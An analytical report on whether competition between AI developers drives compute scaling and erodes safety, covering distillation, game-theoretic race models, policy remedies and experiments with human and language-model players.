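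Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* argues that few inventions gave the first country to have them a lasting advantage. Computers spread to every developed country without changing the overall balance of power. Nuclear weapons are the best counterexample, because the brief American monopoly was enough to end a world war, but other countries soon caught up. The OECD's finding that companies hold their places for only a few months suggests that leads in AI have also been short so far.

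Those examples don't settle what will happen if AI takes over most AI research, because computers and bombs didn't design their own successors. But a developer can act on the fear that a rival will gain a lasting lead even if that belief is wrong. What Coxon and Marks wrote is good evidence that people at Anthropic hold this belief, and weaker evidence about how much it changes the company's spending.

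### The United States and China

The American and Chinese governments both treat AI as a contest. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, reports that successive American administrations have described dominance in AI as the factor that will decide the balance of power this century. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips. Under its doctrine of "civil–military fusion", China expects private companies to help modernise its army.

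American companies have moved closer to their government as well. In 2018 Google's employees walked out over the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, and Google limited its involvement. In 2025 Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI signed deals with the US Department of Defense, and by 2026 several large technology companies were openly taking part in Maven. Chatham House attributes the change partly to high military spending and partly to a sense of patriotic duty.

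Rivalry with China gives companies customers and a public justification for going fast, but its effect on scale is harder to establish. Export controls are the clearest action the American government has taken in the name of the race, and they reduce the compute available to Chinese developers. Epoch AI expects them to help keep the gap between the two countries from narrowing much in the next two or three years. Fear of a Chinese model also did not prompt the code red at OpenAI, whose closest competitors are American. Rivalry with China therefore explains why American companies refuse to stop better than it explains when they release their models.

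Amodei gives this reason himself in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he says that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In his open letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now works on AI risk, rejects this argument. He thinks neither country is prepared to build such systems safely, so it would be dangerous for either to get there first. The disagreement is about whether the leader could control what it built, since winning the race would not protect a country that couldn't.

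### The argument for staying at the frontier

Anthropic has a further reason to keep up, since a cautious company can influence the others only if it is one of the leaders. Anthropic tries to show that responsible practices are possible and to make rivals want to copy them, which Amodei calls the "race to the top". He says the phrase does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. Anthropic publishes safety methods that other companies can use and analyses of risk that help the public judge the whole industry.

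Amodei's main example of this pressure is hiring. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sees a similar effect with customers. Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* reports that Anthropic's reputation for safety has helped it win over large businesses, which gives rivals a commercial reason to copy it.

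Amodei says the race to the top works better for the leading company, because it has more influence over the others, but he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He also calls the race to the bottom "very real". He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, and says the company has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

GPT-5 is a good example of the acceleration he describes. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI was short of time in 2025 partly because models from Anthropic, a company founded to make AI safer, kept beating OpenAI's at programming. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model, and had considered this a disaster.

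The critics think this drawback outweighs the benefit. Bengio points out that each American company believes it must develop the technology first because no other company would use it morally. If they all reason this way, they all speed up, and most of them must be wrong about being the most responsible. He told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but reply that they are locked in a race (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team that summer, wrote that every frontier company underinvests in safety because falling behind would hurt them too much (*Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, 2026).

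Amodei can fairly reply that rivals would have kept building without Anthropic. The question is how much Anthropic added to their speed and how much to their caution. He has first-hand knowledge of the hiring effect, but he also has a stake in the answer, and he does not name in his account the practices that rivals adopted. A record of those practices and when rivals adopted them would be much better evidence. The acceleration is easier to document, because release dates and benchmark scores are public.

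Even if the argument is sound, it leaves open how close to the front a company has to be. Amodei notes that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. A cautious developer could therefore stay slightly behind the best model, keep some influence and add less to competitive pressure. If it fell too far behind, it would lose customers and job candidates, and with them its influence over rivals, but nobody has measured how far that is.

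### When competition favours speed over size

Rivalry can also make a training run smaller. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains how this probably happened with GPT-5. Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New methods for training reasoning models then made it possible to get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. Epoch AI illustrates the saving with round numbers:

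| | Pretraining | Post-training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older methods | $200 million | $2 million | $202 million |
| Reasoning methods, same performance | $20 million | $2 million | $22 million |

OpenAI could have applied the new training methods to GPT-4.5 and got a better model still, but Epoch AI thinks it didn't have time. Experiments on a larger model take longer and use more chips, and the new training also needed data that OpenAI had not yet collected. Meanwhile, its rivals were gaining customers, and people had been expecting a model called GPT-5 since late 2023. OpenAI therefore scaled post-training as far as it could on a smaller model and released GPT-5 in August 2025.

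This account is an outside reconstruction, and Epoch AI acknowledges that OpenAI may have had another motive, since a smaller model is cheaper to run. But the account is plausible. People often confuse the size of the final training run with total spending on research compute. The final run shrank, while OpenAI's spending on research compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Competition seems to have made OpenAI hurry, which favoured a smaller final run.

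Google faced a similar choice in 2026. It released four of its small Flash models in 106 days, but in September it still hadn't released Gemini 3.5 Pro, the large model it had promised for June. In *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*, Shao (2026) cites reports that Google discarded several candidates for the large model because they didn't improve enough on Flash. Small models also take less compute to modify, so several teams could test different changes at once. In one test of programming agents, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 each passed about 74% of the runs, but Flash cost an average of $2.36 per task and Opus cost $11.84.

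Google was still pursuing larger models. It was already pretraining Gemini 4 in July, and one of the resulting models, Carbon, was at the top of a leading index by late October. At Neon's launch, Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* advertised the model as ranking just behind "larger, slower models". A developer with enough chips can compete on speed with its small models and on capability with its large ones.

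Anthropic has presented efficiency as its whole strategy. In January 2026 its president, Daniela Amodei, told CNBC that the winners would be those who got the most performance from their compute, not those who did the most pretraining. Chang and Hsiao report in *Anthropic champions efficiency over scale in AI infrastructure race* that she said the scaling laws still held but were not the only route to success. Anthropic later disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which supports her on the size of training runs.

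Her claim is much less convincing as a description of Anthropic's total compute. By then the company had signed about $100 billion of computing contracts, according to ZDNet Korea, and a month later her brother Dario said its purchases were comparable to those of the biggest companies. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had about two thirds as much computing capacity as OpenAI at the end of 2025. Efficient training helped Anthropic compete with less capacity, but it still had to compete for chips.

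### How followers keep up

Even a tenfold advantage in compute does not guarantee a long lead, so the leading developers remain under pressure from competitors. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI, yet Chinese models have not fallen far behind.

Followers can try to invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods or learn from the leaders' models. Epoch AI doubts that invention favours the followers. Having less compute pushes them to be efficient, but testing new ideas takes a lot of compute, and many of the most important ideas, including the transformer and reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google. Copying helps followers. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several developers built their own within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. But leaders can copy followers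 too, especially when the followers publish their models, and leaders keep improving during the months that a new training run takes.

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, helps the followers more. When DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into smaller models, the results depended heavily on their size and on the test:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (mathematics problems) | GPQA (advanced science questions) |
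|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model came within five points of its teacher on MATH but trailed it by 22 on GPQA, which suggests that distillation passes on some narrow skills much more easily than broad knowledge.

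Distilling a model doesn't take much data. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes about 4 billion tokens, and says MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling its models. Epoch AI guesses, from patchy evidence, that distillation makes a follower's compute several times more effective, but probably not ten times.

A saving of that size would shorten the followers' delay. Suppose a developer has a tenth of the leader's compute, and methods become six times as efficient each year. Without distillation, better methods would take about 15 months to close the gap. If distillation cuts the compute needed by a factor of four, the remaining 2.5-fold gap would take about six months to close. The strongest open-weight model was only about three months behind in December 2026, perhaps because followers' methods improved faster,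 or because the leaders kept their best models private.

Close followers change the leaders' incentives in two opposite ways. They reduce the reward for each expensive model, because the developer has less time to charge a high price for it. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and earns $200 million a month until a cheap copy appears. It pays for itself if the lead lasts six months but not if it lasts three. But a developer with close followers also loses more by standing still. Epoch AI argues that a company can't keep a market advantage for long with a fixed level of capability, so it has to keep improving its models or offer something else, such as better integration with its customers' software.

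So far the second effect seems to have been stronger, or at least the first has not deterred the leaders. OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending on compute kept growing three- or fourfold a year while the followers stayed close behind. If copying became a bigger threat, a leader could also keep its best model for itself or selected customers. It would still have a reason to train larger models, but less reason to release them.

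### Would a monopolist scale more slowly?

Even without rivals, developers would face growing demand from customers. The number of tokens that Google's models process for outside software rose from 16 billion to 22 billion a minute in one quarter of 2026, according to Shao, and Google said it was short of computing capacity. At that rate, use would grow about 3.6-fold in a year, and even a monopolist would need many more chips to meet the demand. It wouldn't necessarily need larger training runs, but OpenAI's business customers have moved quickly to its most capable models, which suggests they would pay for better ones.

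Belief and ambition could also keep developers scaling. DeepMind still aims to build artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can do most of what people can. Dario Amodei, a former biologist, entered the field because he expected AI to speed up medical research. According to Contrary Research, he has said that he and the colleagues who left OpenAI with him in 2020 were convinced that models would keep improving almost without end if developers put more compute into them. They believed this two years before ChatGPT created a mass market for AI.

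The timing supports this explanation. Training compute for notable models grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024, and for most of that period there was no large market for chatbots. If ChatGPT's release had sharply increased the pressure to scale, growth might have sped up afterwards, but estimates over so few years are too uncertain to show whether it did. Laboratories were also already competing for researchers and prestige in the earlier years.

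Google before ChatGPT is the closest thing to a test of whether competition drives scaling. It was widely seen as the leader in AI research, and its researchers had invented the transformer. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in 2025 that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot a few months later, because the chatbot still had a lot of problems. This is unusually direct evidence that a rival brought a release forward. But Pichai was recalling events from several years earlier, and he was describing a launch rather than a training run. DeepMind had already trained Gopher and Chinchilla with more compute than GPT-3 while Google still had no public chatbot.

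Economic theory doesn't settle the matter either, because competition can strengthen or weaken the incentive to invest. Suppose a monopolist earns $10 billion a year from its current model and would earn $14 billion from a better one. The better model is worth $4 billion a year to it, because most of the new sales would replace old ones. Now suppose a company with a rival about to release a better model would earn $7 billion a year if it kept up and $1 billion if it didn't. Keeping up is worth $6 billion a year, so the company invests more than the monopolist, although it earns less. But if followers copied its new model so quickly that keeping up earned it only $3 billion, the better model would be worth $2 billion, and it would invest less than the monopolist.

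A monopolist would also have all the chips that competing developers now divide among themselves. At the end of 2025, the five leading American developers together had about 3.5 times as much computing capacity as OpenAI alone. A single company with all of that capacity could have run a training run about 3.5 times as large as OpenAI could, using the same share of its chips. Competition may therefore lead to more training runs and earlier releases while keeping the largest run smaller than it would otherwise be.

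Better evidence would have to come from the developers' own plans. If a company enlarged a training run or ordered more chips soon after a rival's release, without changing its forecasts of customer demand, competition would be the likely cause. But if a developer kept buying chips just as fast when its nearest rival was a year behind, demand and ambition would explain its scaling better than competition would.

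## What do models and experiments say about safety in a race?

Competition can lead to earlier releases without making them more dangerous, as long as developers keep doing the same safety work. But they may skip precautions to win a race they would otherwise lose, even though this makes a disaster more likely. Researchers have used game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others do, to work out when developers would take that risk. Two studies in 2026 examined how people and language models behave in a simple race of this kind. The results depend heavily on the rules of each game, so they apply to real developers only as far as those rules resemble their situation.

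### Safety as the price of speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which reflects its talent and money, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

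The payoffs are:

- A team that wins and avoids disaster gets 1.
- A team that loses to a rival whose AI works gets 1 − e. The number e is the enmity between teams. It runs from 0, if a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, if a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
- Every team gets 0 in a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff would then be about s − Δ. If it let the leader win, it could expect (1 − e)s. Overtaking therefore gains it nothing as long as

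s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or s ≤ Δ/e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if its lead Δ is at least e.

If the lead is 0.2 and the enmity is 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25, which means a 75% chance of disaster. If it chose 0.5 instead, the second team could win with a safety level just below 0.3. Winning would be worth almost 0.3 to the second team, while losing would be worth only (1 − 0.8) × 0.5 = 0.1.

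If the lead stays at 0.2 but enmity is halved to 0.4, the leader can raise its safety to 0.5, and the chance of disaster falls to 50%. At that level of safety, the second team gets 0.3 whether it overtakes or not. The technology is the same in both cases, and the only difference is how much the teams mind losing.

To find the average danger, Armstrong and colleagues give each team a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. If μ is large, differences in capability usually decide the race, and a team gains little by skipping precautions. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

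| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 19% | 44% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 23% | 45% | 42% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in every row of the table. When capabilities are public, this happens because the leader tends to have a smaller lead when there are more teams. With n teams, the average gap between the top two is μ/(n + 1). When μ = 2, that gap is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five.

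When teams know nothing, adding rivals reduces safety for a different reason. A small cut in safety, ε, raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, however many rivals it has. But the extra danger matters to the team only if it wins, which happens with probability 1/n when there are n teams. With five teams, each team's precautions will probably be irrelevant. Balancing the better chance of winning against the added danger gives a safety level of μ/(en), which falls as n rises.

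The race is more dangerous when teams know each other's positions, because they can tell when a small cut in safety would decide it. A team that doesn't know where it stands gains little from a small cut, since this changes the winner only if two teams happen to be almost level. Teams that know they are almost level have much more reason to make one.

Both results have exceptions. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1%. If enmity and μ are both low, publishing every team's capability can be safer than letting each team know only its own.

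In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) used the model to study a possible remedy, a windfall clause, in which developers promise to donate a large share of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. This makes losing the race less bad, because the winner keeps less and the losers value some of what the donations pay for.

If the teams with a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8 pledge half the prize, and each considers donated money worth 60% as much as money it keeps, their effective enmity falls to 0.5 and the leader's safety rises from 0.25 to 0.40. The winner's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.32, although it gives away half the prize, and the loser's rises from 0.05 to 0.16. Bova and colleagues found that the clause is most attractive to developers when the race is most dangerous. But the teams have to believe that the winner will pay, and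 a company with a hugely powerful AI might be able to escape its promise. Bova and colleagues suggest persuading companies to sign by having the clause take effect only if every competitor has joined.

### How unsafe development can spread

In Armstrong's model, teams choose a safety level once. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with many rounds, in which developers imitate whoever is doing best. In each round, a developer chooses safe or unsafe development. Safe development costs more and moves at speed 1, while unsafe development moves at a higher speed, s (unrelated to the safety level in Armstrong's model). Each round brings some income, and the first developer to finish wins a much larger prize. A developer that always chooses unsafe development has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned.

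In a short race, the prize matters far more than the income along the way. The table shows a developer's average payoff per round when unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development. A payoff of 1 is what each developer gets when both develop safely.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | 1 | 0 |
| Unsafe developer | 3 × (1 − p) | 1.5 × (1 − p) |

Two safe developers share the prize. An unsafe developer with a safe rival takes the whole prize in two thirds of the time, so its payoff per round is 2 × 1.5 = 3 if it avoids disaster. Two unsafe developers share the prize but also get it sooner, so each gets 1.5 per round.

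Developers as a group do better if all of them are safe when the risk of disaster, p, is above 33%, because 1 is then more than 1.5 × (1 − p). If 1.5 is replaced by any value s, the threshold is 1 − 1/s.

Safe development spreads only at a much higher risk. If half the developers are safe and half are unsafe, a safe developer averages (1 + 0)/2, while an unsafe one averages (3 + 1.5) × (1 − p)/2. The safe developer does better only if 1 > 4.5 × (1 − p), so the risk p must be above 78%. The general threshold is 1 − 1/(3s).

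When the risk is between 33% and 78%, the developers would all be better off safe, but imitation leads them to unsafe development. At a risk of 60%, for example, a developer with a safe rival gets 1.2 if it is unsafe and 1 if it is safe. With an unsafe rival, it gets 0.6 if it is unsafe and nothing if it is safe. Each developer therefore does better by being unsafe, whatever its rival does, and both end up with 0.6 instead of 1. Above 67%, being unsafe is no longer an advantage against a safe rival, so an industry that began safe could stay safe, but a mixed one would still drift toward unsafe development.

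With five teams, the upper limit rises from 78% to 94%, because a single unsafe team can take the prize from all the others. The lower limit stays at 33%.

In many repeated games, players can protect cooperation by starting cooperatively and then copying the other player's last move. This doesn't work in a short race, because by the time a safe developer reacts, its unsafe rival is already ahead, and from then on both move at the same speed.

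Copying rivals works much better in a long race, where regular income matters more than a distant prize. Han and colleagues use an example in which the developers share an income of 4 per round and safety costs each of them 1. If nobody detects unsafe behaviour, developers that copy their rivals keep the population safe once the risk exceeds 25%. But in the model, the developers would earn more if they were all unsafe whenever the risk was below 50%. Han and colleagues conclude that developers can be too cautious in a long race, and that regulators need to know which kind of race they face.

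That conclusion depends on counting only the developers' payoffs. If each disaster in the short race also caused outsiders losses nine times as large as the developer's own, the risk above which safe development is best for society would fall from 33% to about 3%. The gap between what is best for society and what developers would choose would then be much wider than in Han and colleagues' figures.

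*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) is a follow-up in which safe developers can slow down an unsafe rival, for example by reporting it or refusing to work with it. This penalty also slows the developer that imposes it. If the penalty is harsh enough to stop the unsafe rival, safe development spreads wherever the risk is above 33%. But penalties can also discourage fast development when the risk is low enough for everyone to gain from the speed. Rewards for safe developers, such as shared staff or knowledge, avoid that problem.

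### When a larger catastrophe doesn't deter

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that when a possible catastrophe would hit everyone, its severity may make no difference to whether developers stop.

Suppose, for example, that two companies are racing to deploy a very powerful AI. Whichever deploys first, there is a 50% chance of a catastrophe in which each company loses 1,000. If there is no catastrophe, the first to deploy gains 100 and the second gains nothing. Deploying first is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 1,000 = −450 on average, while letting the rival go first is worth −500. Going first is better by 50, and would be even if each company stood to lose a million, because the risk is the same whoever goes first.

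Tan calls the conditions under which companies deploy despite expecting a loss the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe makes the region larger, because companies would expect a loss from more deployments but would still go ahead with them. For the same reason, Tan expects that smaller, earlier disasters would not stop the race.

The argument works only if the rival is going to deploy anyway. If both companies waited, each would get 0, which is far better than −450, so a company that trusted its rival to wait would wait too. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), whose model Tan discusses, let the two sides choose before the race begins. They find that restraint can last if the harm from a badly aligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first.

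Tan's result also requires that the rival be no more careful than the company itself. Suppose rushing to deploy carries a 60% risk, while the rival would take longer and reduce the risk to 50%. Going first is then worth −560 and letting the rival go first is worth −500, so a rational company would hold back. The result therefore applies to companies that think their rivals are close behind and at least as reckless.

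Tan proposes making developers liable for the whole harm to both sides, or requiring the winner to share the prize. He recognises that no court could collect damages after human extinction. But he argues that a developer can't know beforehand whether a failure would be limited or total, so the prospect of paying for a limited failure discourages developers from risking either kind.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, distinguishes two reasons AI companies hurry. Each wants to win, and each bears only part of the danger its speed creates. In an illustrative model, three racing companies get through a period of rapid AI progress in 18 months. They would take 69 months under a common rule limiting how much they put into research.

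Gan then removes one motive at a time and measures how much of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule disappears. Ending the contest first closes more than 90% of the gap if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, and 69% if the chance is 25%. Gan's averages over both orders of removal imply that making each company bear the full danger first would close roughly 60% of the gap in the 75% case and 81% in the 25% case. Either change alone would therefore close most of the gap, and their effects overlap.

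One company slowing down alone achieves much less than the common rule. Gan also considers the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed. In the model, the accord doesn't slow the race because each company still gains as much as before from going faster. The estimates in months depend on the values Gan chose, so they are better evidence for ranking the policies than for predicting how long a real race would last.

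### When markets reward safety

The developers in the models described so far have no customers who choose a product because it is safe. In ordinary markets, such customers give companies a reason to be careful, as do courts and regulators.

Bova and colleagues report that Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield identified legal and economic incentives that may encourage AI companies to cut corners on costly safety standards in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). Askell and her co-authors also compared AI with several other industries and expected that existing competition law alone wouldn't control the companies' behaviour.

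Markets reward responsibility best when buyers can recognise it and would suffer without it. A business has good reason to avoid a chatbot that gives its customers false legal advice, but much less reason to pay extra for a model that is harder for strangers to misuse, because most victims of that misuse would not be its customers.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) shows that competition can increase safety spending on the first kind of problem. In the paper's setup, one company provides a language model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. Mistakes damage a business's reputation or bring penalties. Both the provider and the businesses can pay for more safety training to reduce mistakes, with diminishing returns.

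A business that makes fewer mistakes has lower costs, so it can take sales from its competitors. Tsoy's profit formula lets us calculate the gain for two businesses that sell fairly similar products (a substitutability of 0.8, where 1 would mean identical) and each have costs of 0.50 per unit. If one cuts its costs to 0.45 through better safety, its profit rises by 36% and its competitor's falls by 13%, so their combined gain is only 23% of one business's original profit. Competition therefore leads them to spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit.

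The provider may spend too little on safety training because the training helps every business that uses the model, but the provider recovers only part of that benefit through its fees. Frontier developers are in the provider's position, so the encouraging half of the result applies to their customers. Tsoy's main model also has only one provider and, by design, excludes catastrophic risks.

Tsoy finds that a minimum safety standard raises investment, whether it applies to the provider or to the businesses. A very strict standard can slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. Laufer and colleagues (2025) found that weak regulation can leave a system less safe, which could happen, for instance, if a provider did less safety work because a rule required its customer to do it. Their model has one provider and one business, and Tsoy attributes the different result to its simpler treatment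 of safety costs and its lack of direct competition and bargaining. Both models are simplified, so regulators can't assume that a weak rule is harmless or that it will backfire.

### How people behaved in a race

Real people may not behave as these models predict. Fernández Domingos and Han tested this in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), using a game based on Han's earlier work. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and 340 completed the experiment. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. Each participant played a company racing against one other participant.

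The rules were as follows:

- In each round, both players chose at the same time. Safe development moved a player forward by 1 step and unsafe development by 1.5.
- Two safe players earned 1 point each for the round, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If only one was unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6.
- The race lasted at least five rounds. After that, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, which gives an expected length of nine rounds.
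- The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2. In a tie, each got 50.
- A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose all the points from the race. The chance of this was the maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development. A player who lost the race faced no such risk.

Players could see both sides' previous choices, progress, points and accumulated risk. The three versions of the game differed only in the maximum risk. The table gives the share of unsafe choices from the second round on, for the 338 participants in the main analysis. The last two columns show what each player could expect from a nine-round race if both made the same choice throughout.

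| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices | Points if both are always safe | Points if both are always unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 59 | 7 |

When the maximum risk was 90%, two players who always chose unsafe development would lose most of what they could have earned, yet people still chose it more than half the time. The rules may partly explain this. A single unsafe move was enough to beat a rival who always played safe, and in a nine-round race it added only 10 percentage points of risk. A player who made one such move could expect about 99 points, compared with 59 for staying safe throughout.

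Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting the data, and the data did not support them. They expected people to choose unsafe development less often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. People's willingness to take risks, measured by a choice between six gambles before the race, didn't predict how often they chose unsafe development either. The researchers added the 10% version later, and people chose unsafe development significantly more often in it than in the other two.

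The result in the paper's title comes from exploratory analyses, which the researchers had not planned in advance. The clearest pattern was that people followed their rivals. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's unsafe move as after a safe one, in a model that also accounts for the player's own last move and position. Fernández Domingos and Han don't give the rates in the text. A rough conversion gives about 46% after a safe move by the rival and 67% after an unsafe one, assuming that all players are alike and the average rate is 58%.

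The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen safe development in the previous round, being one step further behind was associated with about 1.3 times the odds of an unsafe choice. That would raise a 50% probability to 57%. The effect was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the analysis excluded each player's first move.

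After a player's own unsafe move, the pattern disappeared or reversed. One likely reason is that unsafe development is faster, so people who often choose it also tend to get ahead. The experiment can't separate the effect of a player's position from the effect of the habits that led to it.

People who chose unsafe development in the first round also tended to choose it later. Fernández Domingos and Han reproduced the broad pattern with a mixture of four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move, one starting safe and the other unsafe. In their reference version of the model, the strategy that starts unsafe and then copies did best at intermediate risk.

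The experiment supports the idea that unsafe behaviour spreads from one competitor to another. It doesn't show that competition caused the behaviour, because every player had a rival. Unsafe development also paid more in every round, which gave players a reason to choose it apart from the race. And a company's board has more to lose than a player risking a £2 prize, and more people to restrain it.

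### How language models played the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play this game and compared their choices with the human data. Each model played both sides in at least 30 races. The table shows how often five of the models chose unsafe development. The human figures again leave out the first round.

| Player | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
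|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The Gemini models responded to the risk more than people did, while the two OpenAI models showed no consistent response. Pham and colleagues also tested two larger Claude models. Over the first five rounds, Claude Sonnet 5 made unsafe choices 22% of the time and Claude Opus 5 33%, compared with 56% for people. Opus 5 made unsafe choices nearly all the time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high.

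Even a model with a human-like average played with less variety than a group of people. Pham and colleagues used a clustering program to sort 760 records of the first five rounds into eleven groups with similar moves and positions. Human players appeared in all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5 nano's records fell into three mostly safe groups and all of Opus 5's fell into two.

The models also differed in what predicted their choices. The rival's last move best predicted what people and Sonnet 5 did next, but the gap between the players was a better predictor for GPT-5 nano. In races with three to five players, GPT-5 nano made unsafe choices 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last, which resembles a fear of falling behind. The pattern reversed when its instructions described the company's executive as more willing to take risks. Position made little difference to GPT-5.4 nano's choices.

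Changing those instructions from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the rate of unsafe choices by between 51 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's own attitudes to risk had made almost no difference. Adding competitors had no consistent effect on the models. GPT-5 nano's rate of unsafe choices was 16% with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4 nano's stayed between 83% and 87%.

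It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail on a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated the expected payoff correctly only 17% of the time. The larger models may well do better. Still, a "safe" choice in this game is weak evidence that a model would act safely elsewhere, and the models are poor substitutes for people in studies of how companies race.

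### Do the assumptions fit present developers?

The assumption of a single winner fits the current market badly. Several companies make money from frontier models, and leads have been short, so a company that falls behind can soon retake the lead. The assumption would fit much better if AI took over most AI research and a small lead began to grow. Some people at the leading companies expect this, and in Armstrong's model their belief is enough to create the danger, because enmity measures how bad the teams think losing would be.

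Safety work can slow development, but nobody knows by how much. Testing a model for another month delays its release by a month. Other safety work barely slows development or even helps sell the product. Anthropic's reputation for safety, for example, has helped it sell to large businesses. In Armstrong's model, every unit of safety reduces progress by exactly one unit, and each team knows how likely its AI is to cause a disaster. Real developers have no reliable estimate of that probability and disagree about it. This could make a race more dangerous than the models imply, because the developer that most underestimates the risk has the least reason to wait.

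If a developer lost control of a very powerful AI, the disaster could hurt its rivals as much as the developer itself, as Tan assumes. But most harms so far, such as bad advice or leaked data, have mainly hurt users and the companies involved, and rivals may even gain customers. Tsoy's model and the experiment, where only the player who took the risks could suffer the setback, are closer to these cases. A developer that is careful about ordinary accidents may therefore still take too many risks with a catastrophe that would also hurt its rivals.

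Developers also know a lot about each other. They can test a rival's new model on the day it comes out, though not the models the rival keeps private. Because they have this information and their leads are short, their situation is closest to the bottom row of the table for Armstrong's model, where the danger is greatest. But nobody knows how to convert a lead of, say, three months into a value of Δ. If three months were enough time to make a model safe, the leader could take every precaution and still finish first.

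## Why would faster scaling leave less margin for safety?

Developers in the theoretical models of a race deliberately give up safety to win. A real developer could keep every precaution and still have less margin for safety, because faster progress leaves less time to test each AI model, understand it and build safeguards before the next one.

### The arithmetic of the margin

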